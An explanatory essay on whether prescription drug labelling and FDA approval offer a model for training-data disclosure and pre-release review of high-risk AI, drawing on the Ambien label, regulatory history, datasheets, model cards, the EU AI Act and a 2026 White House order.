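# Drug Labels as a Model for Training-Data Disclosure in High-Risk AI

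## How prescription drug labels work and what training-data disclosure means

A prescription drug label, formally called the prescribing information, is a many-page document for health professionals that describes a medicine's uses, doses, risks, ingredients and trial results. It is separate from the sticker on the pill bottle. In the United States, federal regulation sets the label's headings and their order. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve the wording before the company may sell the drug, and the company must revise the label if it becomes inaccurate.

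Training-data disclosure is a newer and looser practice than drug labelling. The developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system tells users, a regulator or the public where the examples used to train the system came from, what they contain and whom they describe. AI systems now help to decide who gets a diagnosis, a job interview or a loan, and some lawyers and researchers have looked to medicine and food labels for a way to document them. The drug label combines several arrangements that Congress and the FDA added over a century, so whether it is a good model depends on which part is meant.

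### Who writes a label, who approves it and who reads it

According to FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions about Labeling for Prescription Medicines*, the drug company writes the first draft of the label and submits it with its application to sell the drug, along with the supporting data on safety and effectiveness. An FDA team then works through the text throughout the review. The team typically includes doctors who specialise in the disease, pharmacologists, toxicologists, statisticians, experts in medication error and someone whose job is to spot promotional language. They often ask the company for more data to support a particular statement. The draft goes through several rounds of editing, and the company and the FDA must agree on the wording before the FDA will approve the drug and the company can sell it.

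After approval, the FDA posts the text on its database, Drugs@FDA, and the company has 14 days to file an electronic version. That version appears on DailyMed, a public website run by the National Library of Medicine. The two copies can differ. According to the library's *DailyMed Overview*, DailyMed carries the labelling the company most recently submitted, which the FDA may not have verified.

Prescription drug labels are intended for doctors, nurses, physician assistants and pharmacists. For some drugs with serious side effects, the FDA requires pharmacies to give patients a separate Medication Guide, in plainer language, each time they dispense the drug. Patients may also get a leaflet of "consumer medication information", which an outside organisation writes and neither the FDA nor the drug company reviews.

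### A real label, part by part

Ambien is a brand of zolpidem, a sleeping pill that the FDA first approved in 1992. Cosette Pharmaceuticals' *Ambien (zolpidem tartrate) tablets* (2025) is the drug's label as of February 2025. DailyMed's *Ambien (zolpidem tartrate)* is an archived copy of the August 2008 version, from when Sanofi-Aventis sold the drug. Both labels begin with a summary called Highlights, followed by a table of contents and the full text.

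Highlights open with a sentence warning that they do not contain everything a prescriber needs. They then give the year of first approval, a summary of any boxed warning, a dated list of recent major changes, and a line or two on each main topic, with the number of the section that covers it in full. The 2025 Ambien label lists three recent changes, all from February 2022. Highlights also give phone numbers for reporting suspected side effects to the company and to the FDA. *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug* (21 CFR 201.57, 2017) limits the summary of the boxed warning to 20 lines and the rest of Highlights to half a page.

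The full text starts with the boxed warning, if the drug has one. The FDA reserves the box for dangers that may lead to death or serious injury. Ambien's boxed warning is about "complex sleep behaviors." Patients have walked, driven and done other things while not fully awake, and some of them have died. Prescribers must stop the drug at once if a patient has such an episode.

Seventeen numbered sections follow, with the ones that prescribers consult most often near the front. Section 1 lists the indications, the uses that the FDA has approved. Ambien has one, the short-term treatment of insomnia in people who have trouble falling asleep. The section also gives the length of the supporting trials, four to five weeks. Section 2 covers dosage. Women start on 5 mg and men on 5 or 10 mg, because women's bodies clear the drug more slowly. Section 3 describes the tablets (pink for 5 mg, white for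 10 mg). Section 4 lists the contraindications, which identify patients who must not take the drug. Section 5 contains the warnings, which for Ambien include impaired driving the next morning and withdrawal symptoms.

Section 6 lists side effects and their rates in trials. The 2008 label reports that, among people treated for up to ten nights, 7% of the 685 on zolpidem had headaches, compared with 6% of the 473 on placebo. It also cautions that trial rates cannot predict rates in ordinary practice, where patients differ from those in the trials. Section 7 covers interactions with other drugs. Section 8 covers particular groups, such as pregnant women, children and the elderly. In this section, the 2008 label describes an eight-week trial of zolpidem in children aged 6 to 17 who had insomnia and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Children on zolpidem fell asleep no faster than those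 on placebo, and 7.4% of them had hallucinations, compared with none on placebo.

Sections 9 and 10 cover abuse and overdose. Section 11, "Description", is the closest to a list of active and inactive ingredients. The electronic file for Ambien lists seven inactive ingredients for the white tablet and ten for the pink one, which also contains two red colourings and an emulsifier. Sections 12 and 13 explain how the drug acts in the body and what it did to animals. Section 14 summarises the design, participants and results of the trials that established effectiveness. Section 15, for references, is usually missing. Section 16 covers packaging and storage, and section 17 lists what the prescriber should tell the patient.

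Composition is only one of the label's seventeen sections, and it comes late. Most of the label is about what the drug did to people. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Labeling Requirements for Prescription Drugs and/or Insulin* requires companies to base the label on human data wherever possible and forbids them from even implying a use for which they lack substantial evidence.

The two Ambien labels also show how far a text can move while the pill stays the same.

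| | August 2008 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning | None | Complex sleep behaviours |
| Usual starting dose for adults | 10 mg | 5 mg for women, 5 or 10 mg for men |
| Who must not take it | People allergic to zolpidem or to an inactive ingredient | People allergic to zolpidem; people who have had a complex sleep behaviour on Ambien |
| What to do after sleep-driving | Strongly consider stopping | Stop immediately |

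The 2008 label already mentioned sleep-driving, in the second paragraph of subsection 5.3. By 2025 the warning was at the top of the label, and the advice had become an instruction. In its guidance, the FDA now tells prescribers not to give zolpidem, or two related drugs, to anyone who has had such an episode on any of the three. In 2013, more than twenty years after Ambien's approval, FDA officials informed manufacturers that the recommended dose for women should be halved. Another zolpidem product, Intermezzo, had carried a lower dose for women since its approval in November 2011, so for over a year only one of the two labels set a different dose for women, though the active substance was the same.

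### How the regime was built

Around 1900, sellers of patent medicines could put almost any claim on a bottle. *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes how Clark Stanley sold "Snake Oil Liniment" at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, fed food preservatives such as formaldehyde to volunteers and campaigned for honest labels. In 1906 Congress passed the Food and Drugs Act, which banned false labels, but anyone could still sell a drug without prior approval, and enforcement came late. Government chemists tested Stanley's liniment in 1916 and found that it was mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine.

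In 1937 a badly prepared antibiotic, Elixir Sulfanilamide, poisoned more than 100 people, many of them children. The law had not required its maker to test it for safety. A year later the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required companies to submit evidence of safety to the FDA before sale, although an application took effect automatically if the agency didn't object in time.

The next drug disaster, thalidomide, happened mostly abroad. A German company had sold it since 1957 as a sleeping pill and a remedy for morning sickness, and by Javorsky's account it left at least 10,000 children with severe physical defects. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it because the company's evidence of safety was too thin. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug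 works, to report adverse effects, and to wait for FDA approval before selling a new drug. The requirement to prove that a drug works was an odd response, since the problem with thalidomide was its safety and the 1938 law had already given Kelsey the means to stop it. Still, most of the substance of sections 1 and 14 of the modern label comes from that requirement.

FDA changed the format of drug labels because they had grown so long and dense that prescribers struggled to find things in them, not because of any single scandal. It proposed a new layout in December 2000 and issued the final rule, *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006), just over five years later. The rule introduced Highlights and the current order of sections. According to FDA's *Prescribing Information Resources*, the layout reduces harm from professionals misunderstanding or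 misapplying drug information. Some older drugs still use an earlier layout, which the eCFR's *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug* sets out separately.

A 2007 law, passed after safety problems with the painkiller Vioxx, lets the FDA require a company to add new information about a serious risk to a drug's label. A trial in 2000 had found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older drug. At the time, the FDA could only negotiate the label's wording with the manufacturer, Merck, and the finding was not added until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004.

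### What training data is and why its origin matters

Most modern AI systems learn from examples, called training data. A developer builds a model with many adjustable values, called parameters, runs an example through it, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After millions of repetitions, the model gives passable answers on cases that were not in the training data. For a tool that detects skin cancer, an example might be a photograph paired with a dermatologist's diagnosis. For a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, the examples are mostly stretches of text with the next word to predict. Developers normally hold back a separate set of examples, the test data, to measure how well the finished model performs. An account of the training data describes what the model was built from, which is different information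 from its test results.

The coverage of training data matters because a model does best on cases that resemble its examples. The law professor Gerke (2023) gives a hypothetical case in *"Nutrition Facts Labels" for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*. At the annual skin check of Alicia, a 46-year-old Black woman, her dermatologist photographs her moles with a newly authorised AI tool. The tool reports no cancer and suggests another look in twelve months, but one of the moles is an early melanoma. The developer had trained the tool mainly on images of white skin, and the labelling didn't give the racial make-up of the data or warn about the gap. A similar imbalance exists in real training data. Google trained a dermatology app on almost 65,000 skin images, 90% of which showed people with fair, darker white or light brown skin. That figure gives a doctor reason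 to suspect that the app is less reliable on dark skin, but it doesn't show how many more cancers the app would miss.

Origin means where the examples came from and how they were collected. It matters partly because data reflects the habits of the place that produced it. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had dropped an experimental hiring tool after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The tool had learned from ten years of applications to the company, most of them from men. No single résumé was faulty, so to spot the problem a reviewer would have had to know that the résumés came from applicants to a male-dominated employer.

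People also ask where training data came from for reasons that have little to do with whether a model works. Developers of language models have gathered much of their text from the open web, and authors, publishers and ordinary people want to know whether it includes their work or personal details. A copyright owner looks for the names of sources, while a hospital buying a diagnostic tool wants to know whether the patients in the data resemble its own. One document will not easily serve both, and proposals for disclosure differ a good deal depending on which of these readers their drafters had in mind.

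### What "high-risk" means

The EU AI Act, a general law on AI from 2024, has the fullest legal definition of high-risk AI. A system can qualify in two ways. The first is to be a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers and that an outside body must check before sale, as with many medical devices and some machines and lifts. The second is to have an intended use on a list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. A system on that list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task, unless it profiles individuals.

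In ordinary use, "high-risk AI" refers more loosely to any AI whose errors can seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights. This sense is more useful for comparing the European law with American rules, because the United States has no single statutory list of high-risk AI.

The European definition of high-risk depends on what the provider intends the system to do, much as an indication on a drug label specifies the drug's intended use. This is awkward for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks their developers never specified. Suppose a company builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of another firm's language model. The screening tool is high-risk, but the language model is not, and the Act regulates it under separate provisions. Nearly all the training data went into the language model, so the company with the heavier legal duties may know little about the data,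 while the firm that knows about the data may not know that anyone is using its model to screen applicants. A drug company writing a label does not have this problem, because it knows both what is in the pill and which use it is asking the FDA to approve.

### Datasheets, model cards and public summaries

Researchers began to propose standard documents for datasets well before any law required them. Timnit Gebru and colleagues circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018 and published the final version in 2021. They took the idea from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet that lists its operating limits and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* contains more than fifty questions for a dataset's creators. The questions cover why they made the dataset, what it contains and lacks, how they collected it, whether the people in it consented, how they cleaned and labelled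 it, which uses suit it and which do not, how they distribute it, and who will maintain it. The answers are mostly prose. Gebru and her colleagues hoped that the answers would inform users and that writing them would make creators think. Also in 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman suggested "data statements" for collections of language, which record details such as who the speakers were, and a group from Harvard and the MIT Media Lab produced a "dataset nutrition label" modelled on food packaging.

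Model cards, the best-known format for documenting AI models, describe the trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented the idea in January 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A card is meant to be one or two pages long and has nine headings, including intended use, performance, evaluation data, training data and ethical considerations. Most distinctively, developers are expected to report performance separately for different groups, such as by age, sex or skin type, because a good average can hide poor results for some groups. Mitchell and colleagues asked for less on training data. They accepted that developers might be unable to give the details, and in that case asked only for a minimal account of how the data is distributed across the relevant groups.

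Legislators introduced the public summary of training data. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that developers of generative AI publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The final AI Act extended this to all training content and to every provider of a general-purpose model, and the European Commission issued a template in July 2025. Such a summary is much less detailed than a datasheet. It describes an entire body of training material, which may run to trillions of words, by broad type and main source, and it serves outsiders such as copyright owners at least as much as the people who use the model.

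Gerke's proposal for medical AI is the closest to the drug label. She argues for labelling standards, in the style of the nutrition panel on food, that cover eleven kinds of information, including dataset details. By late 2022 the FDA had cleared or approved more than 520 medical devices that use AI. She found that many of them gave users no breakdown of their data by sex or race, even though the FDA had reviewed them before sale. Evidently, a regulator that can keep a product off the market may still not get this information to users if it isn't a required heading.

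### What a rule could copy

A rule on training data could copy the standard format of drug labels, with the law setting the sections, their order and perhaps their length, and developers filling them in. It could copy the approval process, with officials checking the developer's account against the underlying evidence and nobody allowed to sell the system until those officials are satisfied. Or it could copy the system for updates, with a duty to revise the document when it becomes inaccurate, a channel for reporting harm, and an authority that can require changes.

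These parts of drug regulation can exist separately. From 1906 to 1938, the United States had a law against false labels but no review before sale. From 1938 to 2007, it had that review, but the FDA had to negotiate with companies to add new warnings for drugs already in use. DailyMed still carries labels for unapproved prescription drugs, and the FDA has evaluated neither the wording of those labels nor the safety of the drugs. But the parts also depend on one another. Section 14 of a drug label can summarise trials because companies need trials to get approval. A legislature that copied only the section heading would have no assurance that companies had solid evidence to report under it.

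The question for high-risk AI is therefore which of the three a training-data rule should copy, and whether the contents would still be useful when the regulator cannot block a sale or order a correction.

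## Three answers to whether AI should copy drug labels

People who compare AI with medicine disagree about which part of drug regulation makes it effective. Some want a label with standard headings on every AI tool that could hurt someone if it went wrong. Others think a label does little without an approval gate, which bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has reviewed the evidence and approved it. A third group thinks drugs are the wrong comparison, either because approval is slow and expensive or because AI is too hard to define and its harms too hard to foresee.

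People who give different answers are often talking about different products. Most of those who argue for labels study hospital software, while much of the debate over approval is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. An argument about a tool that analyzes skin photographs may not apply to a chatbot.

### The case for copying the label

In *Using labels to limit AI misuse in health* (2024), Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University and Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT argue that AI systems in health care should carry "responsible use" labels modelled on the ones the FDA requires for prescription drugs. According to a blog post of the same title (Eva, 2024), their label has eight headings: approved uses, unapproved uses, use in specific populations, side effects, adverse reactions, warnings and precautions, completed studies, and ingredients.

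Most of these clearly correspond to a section of the drug label. "Completed studies" matches section 14, where a drug company summarises its trials, and "ingredients" matches section 11. "Unapproved usage" is unusual because a drug label names the approved uses and mostly leaves out the others, whereas Nsoesie and Ghassemi want developers to warn hospitals against particular uses.

Ghassemi explained the reasoning in an interview about the commentary for MIT News' *3 Questions*. Doctors often rely on things they don't fully understand. Scientists still don't know exactly how acetaminophen (paracetamol) works, and clinicians aren't expected to service MRI scanners. This is tolerable because someone else has certified the drug or machine for a particular use, and because doctors can report a side effect or call a technician if something goes wrong. Many predictive models reach hospitals without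 that certification or follow-up. A model's accuracy also depends on circumstances that a doctor can't see in its output. Ghassemi therefore thinks developers should at least disclose the facts a doctor needs to judge whether the model suits the job.

Ghassemi groups those facts under time, place and manner. Time matters because medical practice changes. Hospitals worked very differently during the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, so a user should know whether the data includes that period. Place matters because models trained in one location tend to do worse in another. For a model that predicts a single outcome, she thinks a hospital that knows when and where the training data came from can make an intelligent decision about using the model.

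She is more cautious about generative models, which can do many tasks. For these models, time and place may be less informative, and users need clearer direction on the manner of use. Even the most committed advocate of AI labels therefore expects the "ingredients" heading to be less useful for general-purpose models than for narrow ones. Suppose a developer has tested a model that reads a patient's notes and proposes billing codes. The developer can disclose on the label that the model tends to overbill for some conditions, and should also warn hospitals against using it to decide which patients see a specialist.

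Ghassemi also argues that developers will think harder about their data if they know they will have to write a label. Her example is a model trained only on dialogue from male chatbot users. Nobody would want to put that on a label, so a developer who expected to write one would presumably collect more data. Writing down whom the data describes, what period it covers and how the team decided what to leave out can reveal problems before anyone uses the model.

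This is plausible, and Gebru and her colleagues hoped datasheets would have the same effect. But it relies on developers fearing embarrassment, and a developer who expects nobody to compare the label with the data can write "a broad sample of users" and carry on.

The label is also meant to influence buyers. Nsoesie and Ghassemi write, in a passage that Eva quotes, that when hospitals depart from the prescribed uses, the label "forces them to take responsibility." A hospital that uses billing software to choose who gets a referral could no longer say it didn't know that use was unapproved. But a long enough list of unapproved uses could also shift most of the blame from developers to the people using the software.

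Ghassemi wants developers and deployers to write the first version of the label, and she wants someone to validate its claims before deployment. In health care, she suggests, this could involve many agencies of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. Such a check goes much of the way toward requiring approval, but she leaves open what should happen to a model whose claims fail it. The scheme would be a labelling rule if the developer only had to correct the wording, but it would amount to drug regulation if no hospital could use the model until an official was satisfied.

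### The case for approval first

Advocates of approval start from the fact that much of the information on a drug label did not exist until the law made companies produce it. Kapczynski (2018), a law professor at Yale, gives the fullest version of this argument in *Dangerous Times*, though she was writing about drugs, not AI.

People usually explain the FDA's power in one of two ways. Either the agency protects patients from dangerous pills, or it vouches for quality to buyers who can't judge it for themselves. Kapczynski thinks both explanations miss its main job. If the FDA only graded evidence, private bodies could compete with it, as the legal scholar Richard Epstein has proposed. Her reply is that without the FDA there would be much less evidence to grade, and that it would be lopsided. The argument goes like this:

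1. Drugs are so complicated that only large trials show what they do. These typically take years and cost many millions of dollars.
2. A company with a patent makes money from good news about its drug and loses money from bad news. It has every reason to look for benefits and little reason to look for harms.
3. A rival would gain from bad news about the drug, but so would every other rival, so each would prefer that someone else paid for the trial.
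4. An unregulated market will therefore produce too little evidence, and what it does produce will lean towards the favourable.
5. The FDA controls whether a company may market a drug for a given use, so it can demand balanced evidence as the price of entry.

On this account approval creates the knowledge, and the label only passes it on.

Her best supporting evidence is the rule on unapproved uses of drugs. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors may prescribe it for any other, but the company may not promote it for those other uses. The rule seems inconsistent as a safety measure, because it lets doctors prescribe for uses that may be dangerous and stops companies from promoting uses that may be safe. It makes more sense as an incentive. Companies are much better placed than doctors to run trials, so the law bars them from marketing a drug for a new use until they produce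 the evidence.

Vioxx, the painkiller whose heart risks took two years to reach its label, shows how the incentive works and where it falls short. Scientists at Merck, the manufacturer, worried early on about side effects on the heart, but none of the studies Merck ran to win approval were designed to measure them. The key evidence came later, when Merck had to run more trials to add a new indication. Kapczynski counts this as a success for the FDA's control over marketing. But the FDA had also approved the drug without a study designed to answer the most important question about it, and she concedes that the agency has not always policed the problem well.

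The FDA also checks the evidence. In one of her examples, researchers in 2008 compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what had appeared in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive. The journals had published 51 of the 74, and 48 of those (94%) looked positive, so a doctor who read every published paper would have thought the drugs almost never failed a trial.

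Outsiders find it hard to correct for unpublished trial data. The Cochrane group, a respected non-profit that pools the results of trials, first reviewed the flu drug Tamiflu largely favorably. It then spent four years trying to get the unpublished data from the manufacturer, Roche. When it succeeded, it reversed its conclusion and no longer recommended the drug for reducing symptoms. The FDA can demand such data and has the staff to read it. One application for a single indication ran to 417,000 pages, and the FDA's Office of New Drugs employs more than 1,000 people.

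The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) applies this argument to AI. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists to ask whether the country needed an FDA for AI. Kapczynski sat on the project's advisory council, so the two works aren't independent.

AI Now sees the AI industry as roughly where the drug industry was before the FDA, opaque and confident in claims it has little reason to test. Fines don't change this because the largest firms treat them as a routine expense, but being kept off the market would. The institute concludes that approval before sale is potentially the strongest point for intervention, because that is when a company most needs the regulator's consent. Even the FDA loses much of its power over a drug once it is on sale.

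The institute also objects to the way AI companies test their own products. In "red teaming", testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but the company usually chooses the methods and measures, and the exercise doesn't show whether the system does anything useful. A drug company has to show that its drug is both safe and effective. AI Now thinks policymakers have neglected effectiveness when comparing AI to drugs, and that some AI products would struggle to prove theirs.

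One of its points weakens the case for copying the label alone. The usual reader of a drug label is a doctor, who has a professional duty to the patient, but an employer who reads a label on hiring software has no such duty to the applicant. AI Now distinguishes the users who buy AI from the people they use it on, who often don't know about it and can't refuse. Doctors and insurers can also decline to prescribe or pay for a drug they distrust, which provides a second safeguard when the FDA's review has been too lax. Loan applicants have few such people to protect them from a lender's software.

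Kapczynski's argument for approval applies less well to training data, because it concerns facts that nobody knows until somebody pays for a trial. The developer of a melanoma detector already has its training images. If it recorded skin type, it can count the images of dark skin in an afternoon, and if it didn't, it can still count them at moderate expense. A disclosure rule could make that number public without an approval requirement. But a dermatologist would rather know how many melanomas the tool misses on dark skin, and finding out takes a study that the developer may not want to run. The argument for approval is therefore much stronger for the performance section of an AI label than for the section on training data. Large language models fall in between, because a developer that has collected trillions of words from the web may have to do substantial work to find out what they contain.

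### Tutt's agency for algorithms

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt, then a Department of Justice lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed a full agency whose approval companies would need before selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms. Companies would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that they had taken steps against harmful misuse.

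Tutt gives three reasons for treating algorithms like drugs. Ordinary buyers can't assess them. When they cause harm, it is hard to trace the cause or decide who is responsible, so lawsuits come too slowly to correct the problem. And some, such as those that drive cars or help run the power grid, could do grave damage at once. Training data is one reason causes are hard to trace. If a company's screening software rejects too many women, the fault could be a programmer's typing error, a prejudice the software picked up from the data, or chance. If the company bought the data from another company, it also isn't clear how much of the blame belongs to the seller.

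Under Tutt's scheme, the agency can choose how much disclosure to require. The lightest option is to have an outside organisation certify the code or the training data and keep it secret. A stricter option is to have companies describe in general terms how an algorithm works, how well it works and which errors it is most likely to make, much as listed companies describe their business to investors. The strictest is to make companies publish technical details, overriding state protection for trade secrets if necessary. The agency also has a separate and stronger power to require approval before sale, for cases where disclosure isn't enough.

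His sample standards show what approval might involve. The maker of a self-driving car would have to show, with 95% statistical confidence, that it would be in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure taken from American roads in 2012. The maker of hiring software would have to show with the same confidence that it didn't under-represent any protected group by more than 20%. Because both standards measure results, a regulator could apply them without knowing anything about the training data, so an FDA for AI wouldn't automatically bring that data into the open. The data would become useful mainly when a product failed and someone had to work out why.

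Tutt goes beyond drug law in suggesting that if the agency approved a driving algorithm for motorways only, using it elsewhere could bring legal penalties. The FDA does not penalise doctors for prescribing outside the label. Nsoesie and Ghassemi's "unapproved usage" heading would only be a warning, but under Tutt's scheme it could be legally binding.

Tutt replies to those who think it is too early for such an agency that there may be hardly any time between too early and too late. He also points out that Congress strengthened the FDA only after people had been hurt, by Elixir Sulfanilamide and later by thalidomide, and he would rather not wait for the equivalent in AI. This history supports him on the timing of reform. It is weaker evidence that approval was the right remedy for every danger, because legislators who act after a disaster tend to pass whatever bill has already been proposed.

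### "Just like an FDA drug": the White House in 2026

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order on how the government should evaluate advanced AI before release. He said companies would release future models "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026).

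Hassett worried that models such as Mythos, from the AI company Anthropic, could help people break into computer systems. The order was meant to protect business and government networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Hassett was borrowing only one idea from drug regulation, a safety test before release. He wasn't proposing a label, and a test of hacking ability doesn't require anyone to document training data.

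Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, writes that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down Hassett's remark inside the administration. A leaked draft of the order made the scheme voluntary, gave the government access to the most advanced models for 90 days before launch, and ruled out any reading of the text that would create mandatory licensing. President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony, saying that the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had each spoken to him in the hours before.

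In a revised order signed on 2 June, Trump asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, runs the classified tests, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains. The order covers models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the process for setting that threshold is also classified.

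The signed order kept the clause against mandatory licensing. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* describes the clause as an explicit rejection of the FDA comparison officials had made a month earlier. Sacks took a similar view and approved. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports a post in which he reassured people who feared that the order could "morph into an 'FDA for AI'". Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026), in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, describe a social media post in which the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models at all.

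Companies may not feel free to decline. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises businesses, describes the scheme as a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the order "supposedly" made the process voluntary. It argues that the arrangement has most of the faults of compulsory vetting and may make some of them worse.

Görgen, a Brazilian policy specialist, thinks the choice of the NSA as tester was the biggest departure from the FDA model. He was writing about the May draft, but the June order kept the NSA in the same role. The FDA is a civilian agency created by Congress. It consults the public on its rules and publishes its reviews, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. An intelligence agency works in secret by default. The result is nearly the opposite of a drug label, because a few officials learn about one kind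 of danger through a nominally voluntary process, while the hospital or employer that later uses the model learns nothing.

### The case against the drug model

The usual objection to an FDA for AI is that delays would do harm, and the strongest reason given is that AI has so many uses. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding up a drug makes patients with one disease wait, while holding up one frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy, because AI can help to read scans, speed up the search for drugs, match patients to clinical trials, detect fraud and find security holes. Delaying a model might therefore do even more harm than holding back a treatment.

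The essay adds that approval favours large companies. They can hire lawyers and lobbyists and survive a late launch, which start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers often can't. So a rule meant to discipline the biggest AI firms could protect them from competition.

Critics of the FDA have long complained that officials err on the side of caution because they get blamed when an approved drug does harm but seldom when a good drug arrives late. The Cato Institute worries that a government that can decide when an AI model is safe enough for release can use that power against companies it dislikes. Cato thinks the temptation is especially strong with AI because people use it to write and make pictures, which gives officials a reason to care about what it produces.

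The critics conclude from these premises that companies should be free to release AI without asking permission, and that the law should deal with harms when they appear. Some would also reject labels. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson list transparency mandates and "nutrition labels" for algorithms alongside licensing among proposals they think would lead to stagnation.

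Advocates of approval concede some of this. AI Now calls the FDA a clear example of how regulation can hold back competition. It cites an estimate that drug company fees fund 65% of the agency's work, and notes that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation. It still thinks that a well-designed regulator can manage these problems, and that an orderly market benefits industry too.

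A better reply to the complaint about cost is that approval need not cover everything. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI policy could learn from the FDA, describes how the agency asks for more tests and closer monitoring as a product becomes riskier or more novel. Tutt would likewise leave the vast majority of algorithms alone. This reply works fairly well for a melanoma detector, where the delay affects one product and a mistake can be fatal. It works less well for frontier models, which a risk-based rule would delay longest.

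Most arguments against an FDA for AI are arguments against requiring approval before sale. The objection that regulation delays useful products has little force against a labelling rule that lets companies sell a product while they document it. Such a rule still costs money, and a fixed cost weighs more on a small firm, but it doesn't keep a useful product from anyone.

### Is there a product to approve?

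Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell make a different argument in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Carpenter, a political scientist whose history of the FDA both Tutt and Kapczynski cite, does not oppose drug regulation. He and Ezell define approval regulation as required experiments plus a government licence that depends at least partly on the results, and they ask whether it makes sense for frontier AI. Their doubts do not depend on how much review costs or how long it takes.

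One doubt is whether an AI model is a fixed product, as a drug is. A tablet of zolpidem is the same in every pharmacy, but a developer may revise a language model after release, another company may train it further on its own data, and a third may connect it to a hospital's records. If a regulator approves the original model, it isn't obvious that the approval means anything for the version the hospital uses. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that many organisations share the work of building and running an AI system, so it is unclear which of them should apply for the licence.

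The other main doubt is whether a drug-style trial can capture the harms of AI. Economists distinguish risk, where one can list the possible outcomes and estimate how likely each is, from "Knightian" uncertainty, named after Frank Knight, where one can't. A drug trial deals with risk. The company and the FDA agree in advance on what to measure, and the company then recruits patients and counts the outcomes. Nobody can list every harm from a model that can do thousands of things, and a trial can't measure a harm its designers haven't imagined. Harms may also spread from one user or system to others, which a trial on separate patients isn't built to detect.

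Carpenter and Ezell think that approval would suit frontier AI poorly if regulators applied it simplistically, but that experience with other rules, along with better testing, could overcome some of the problems. They don't conclude that governments should leave frontier AI alone.

*Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic about the same models. It proposes an approval process modelled mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration's process for new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list requirements, and the developer would plan an experiment to satisfy each one. Few companies can afford to train such models, and all do it in much the same way, so the regulator would have few applicants and a standard process to supervise.

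But *Certified Safe* identifies five obstacles, including writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments to test them. Those two are practical forms of the uncertainty that troubles Carpenter and Ezell. Requiring permission before training helps establish what the product is, at least for the original model, but it doesn't settle what happens after other companies adapt it.

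Their argument is much weaker against narrow tools. A melanoma detector is rather like a drug because it has an intended use, a target population and an error rate that a hospital can measure. Most systems on the EU's high-risk list also have a stated purpose, but the argument still applies to those that run on a general-purpose model.

### Where they agree, and what would settle the rest

There is less disagreement about general-purpose models than the slogans suggest. Ghassemi expects the origin of the data to be less informative for these models. AI Now thinks the FDA's methods work best on finished applications and may be unworkable for the underlying models, because no one can foresee every use. When asked whether the country needed an FDA for AI, many of its experts answered "No, at least not in that exact form". Carpenter and Ezell would largely agree with that.

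Documentation as a minimum also has a good deal of support. AI Now wants developers of general-purpose models to document their training data even if nobody has to approve the models, because companies that build medical or hiring tools on them can't evaluate those tools properly without the documentation. Gerke's food-style label for medical AI includes details of the dataset. Price (2017), in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, wants disclosure so that hospitals, doctors and insurers can evaluate medical algorithms alongside the FDA, which would mediate without dominating. Price's proposal suggests that policymakers don't have to choose entirely between labels and approval, since a regulator could do some of the checking and leave the rest to buyers with the money and expertise for it. Thierer and Chilson do not support documentation as a minimum.

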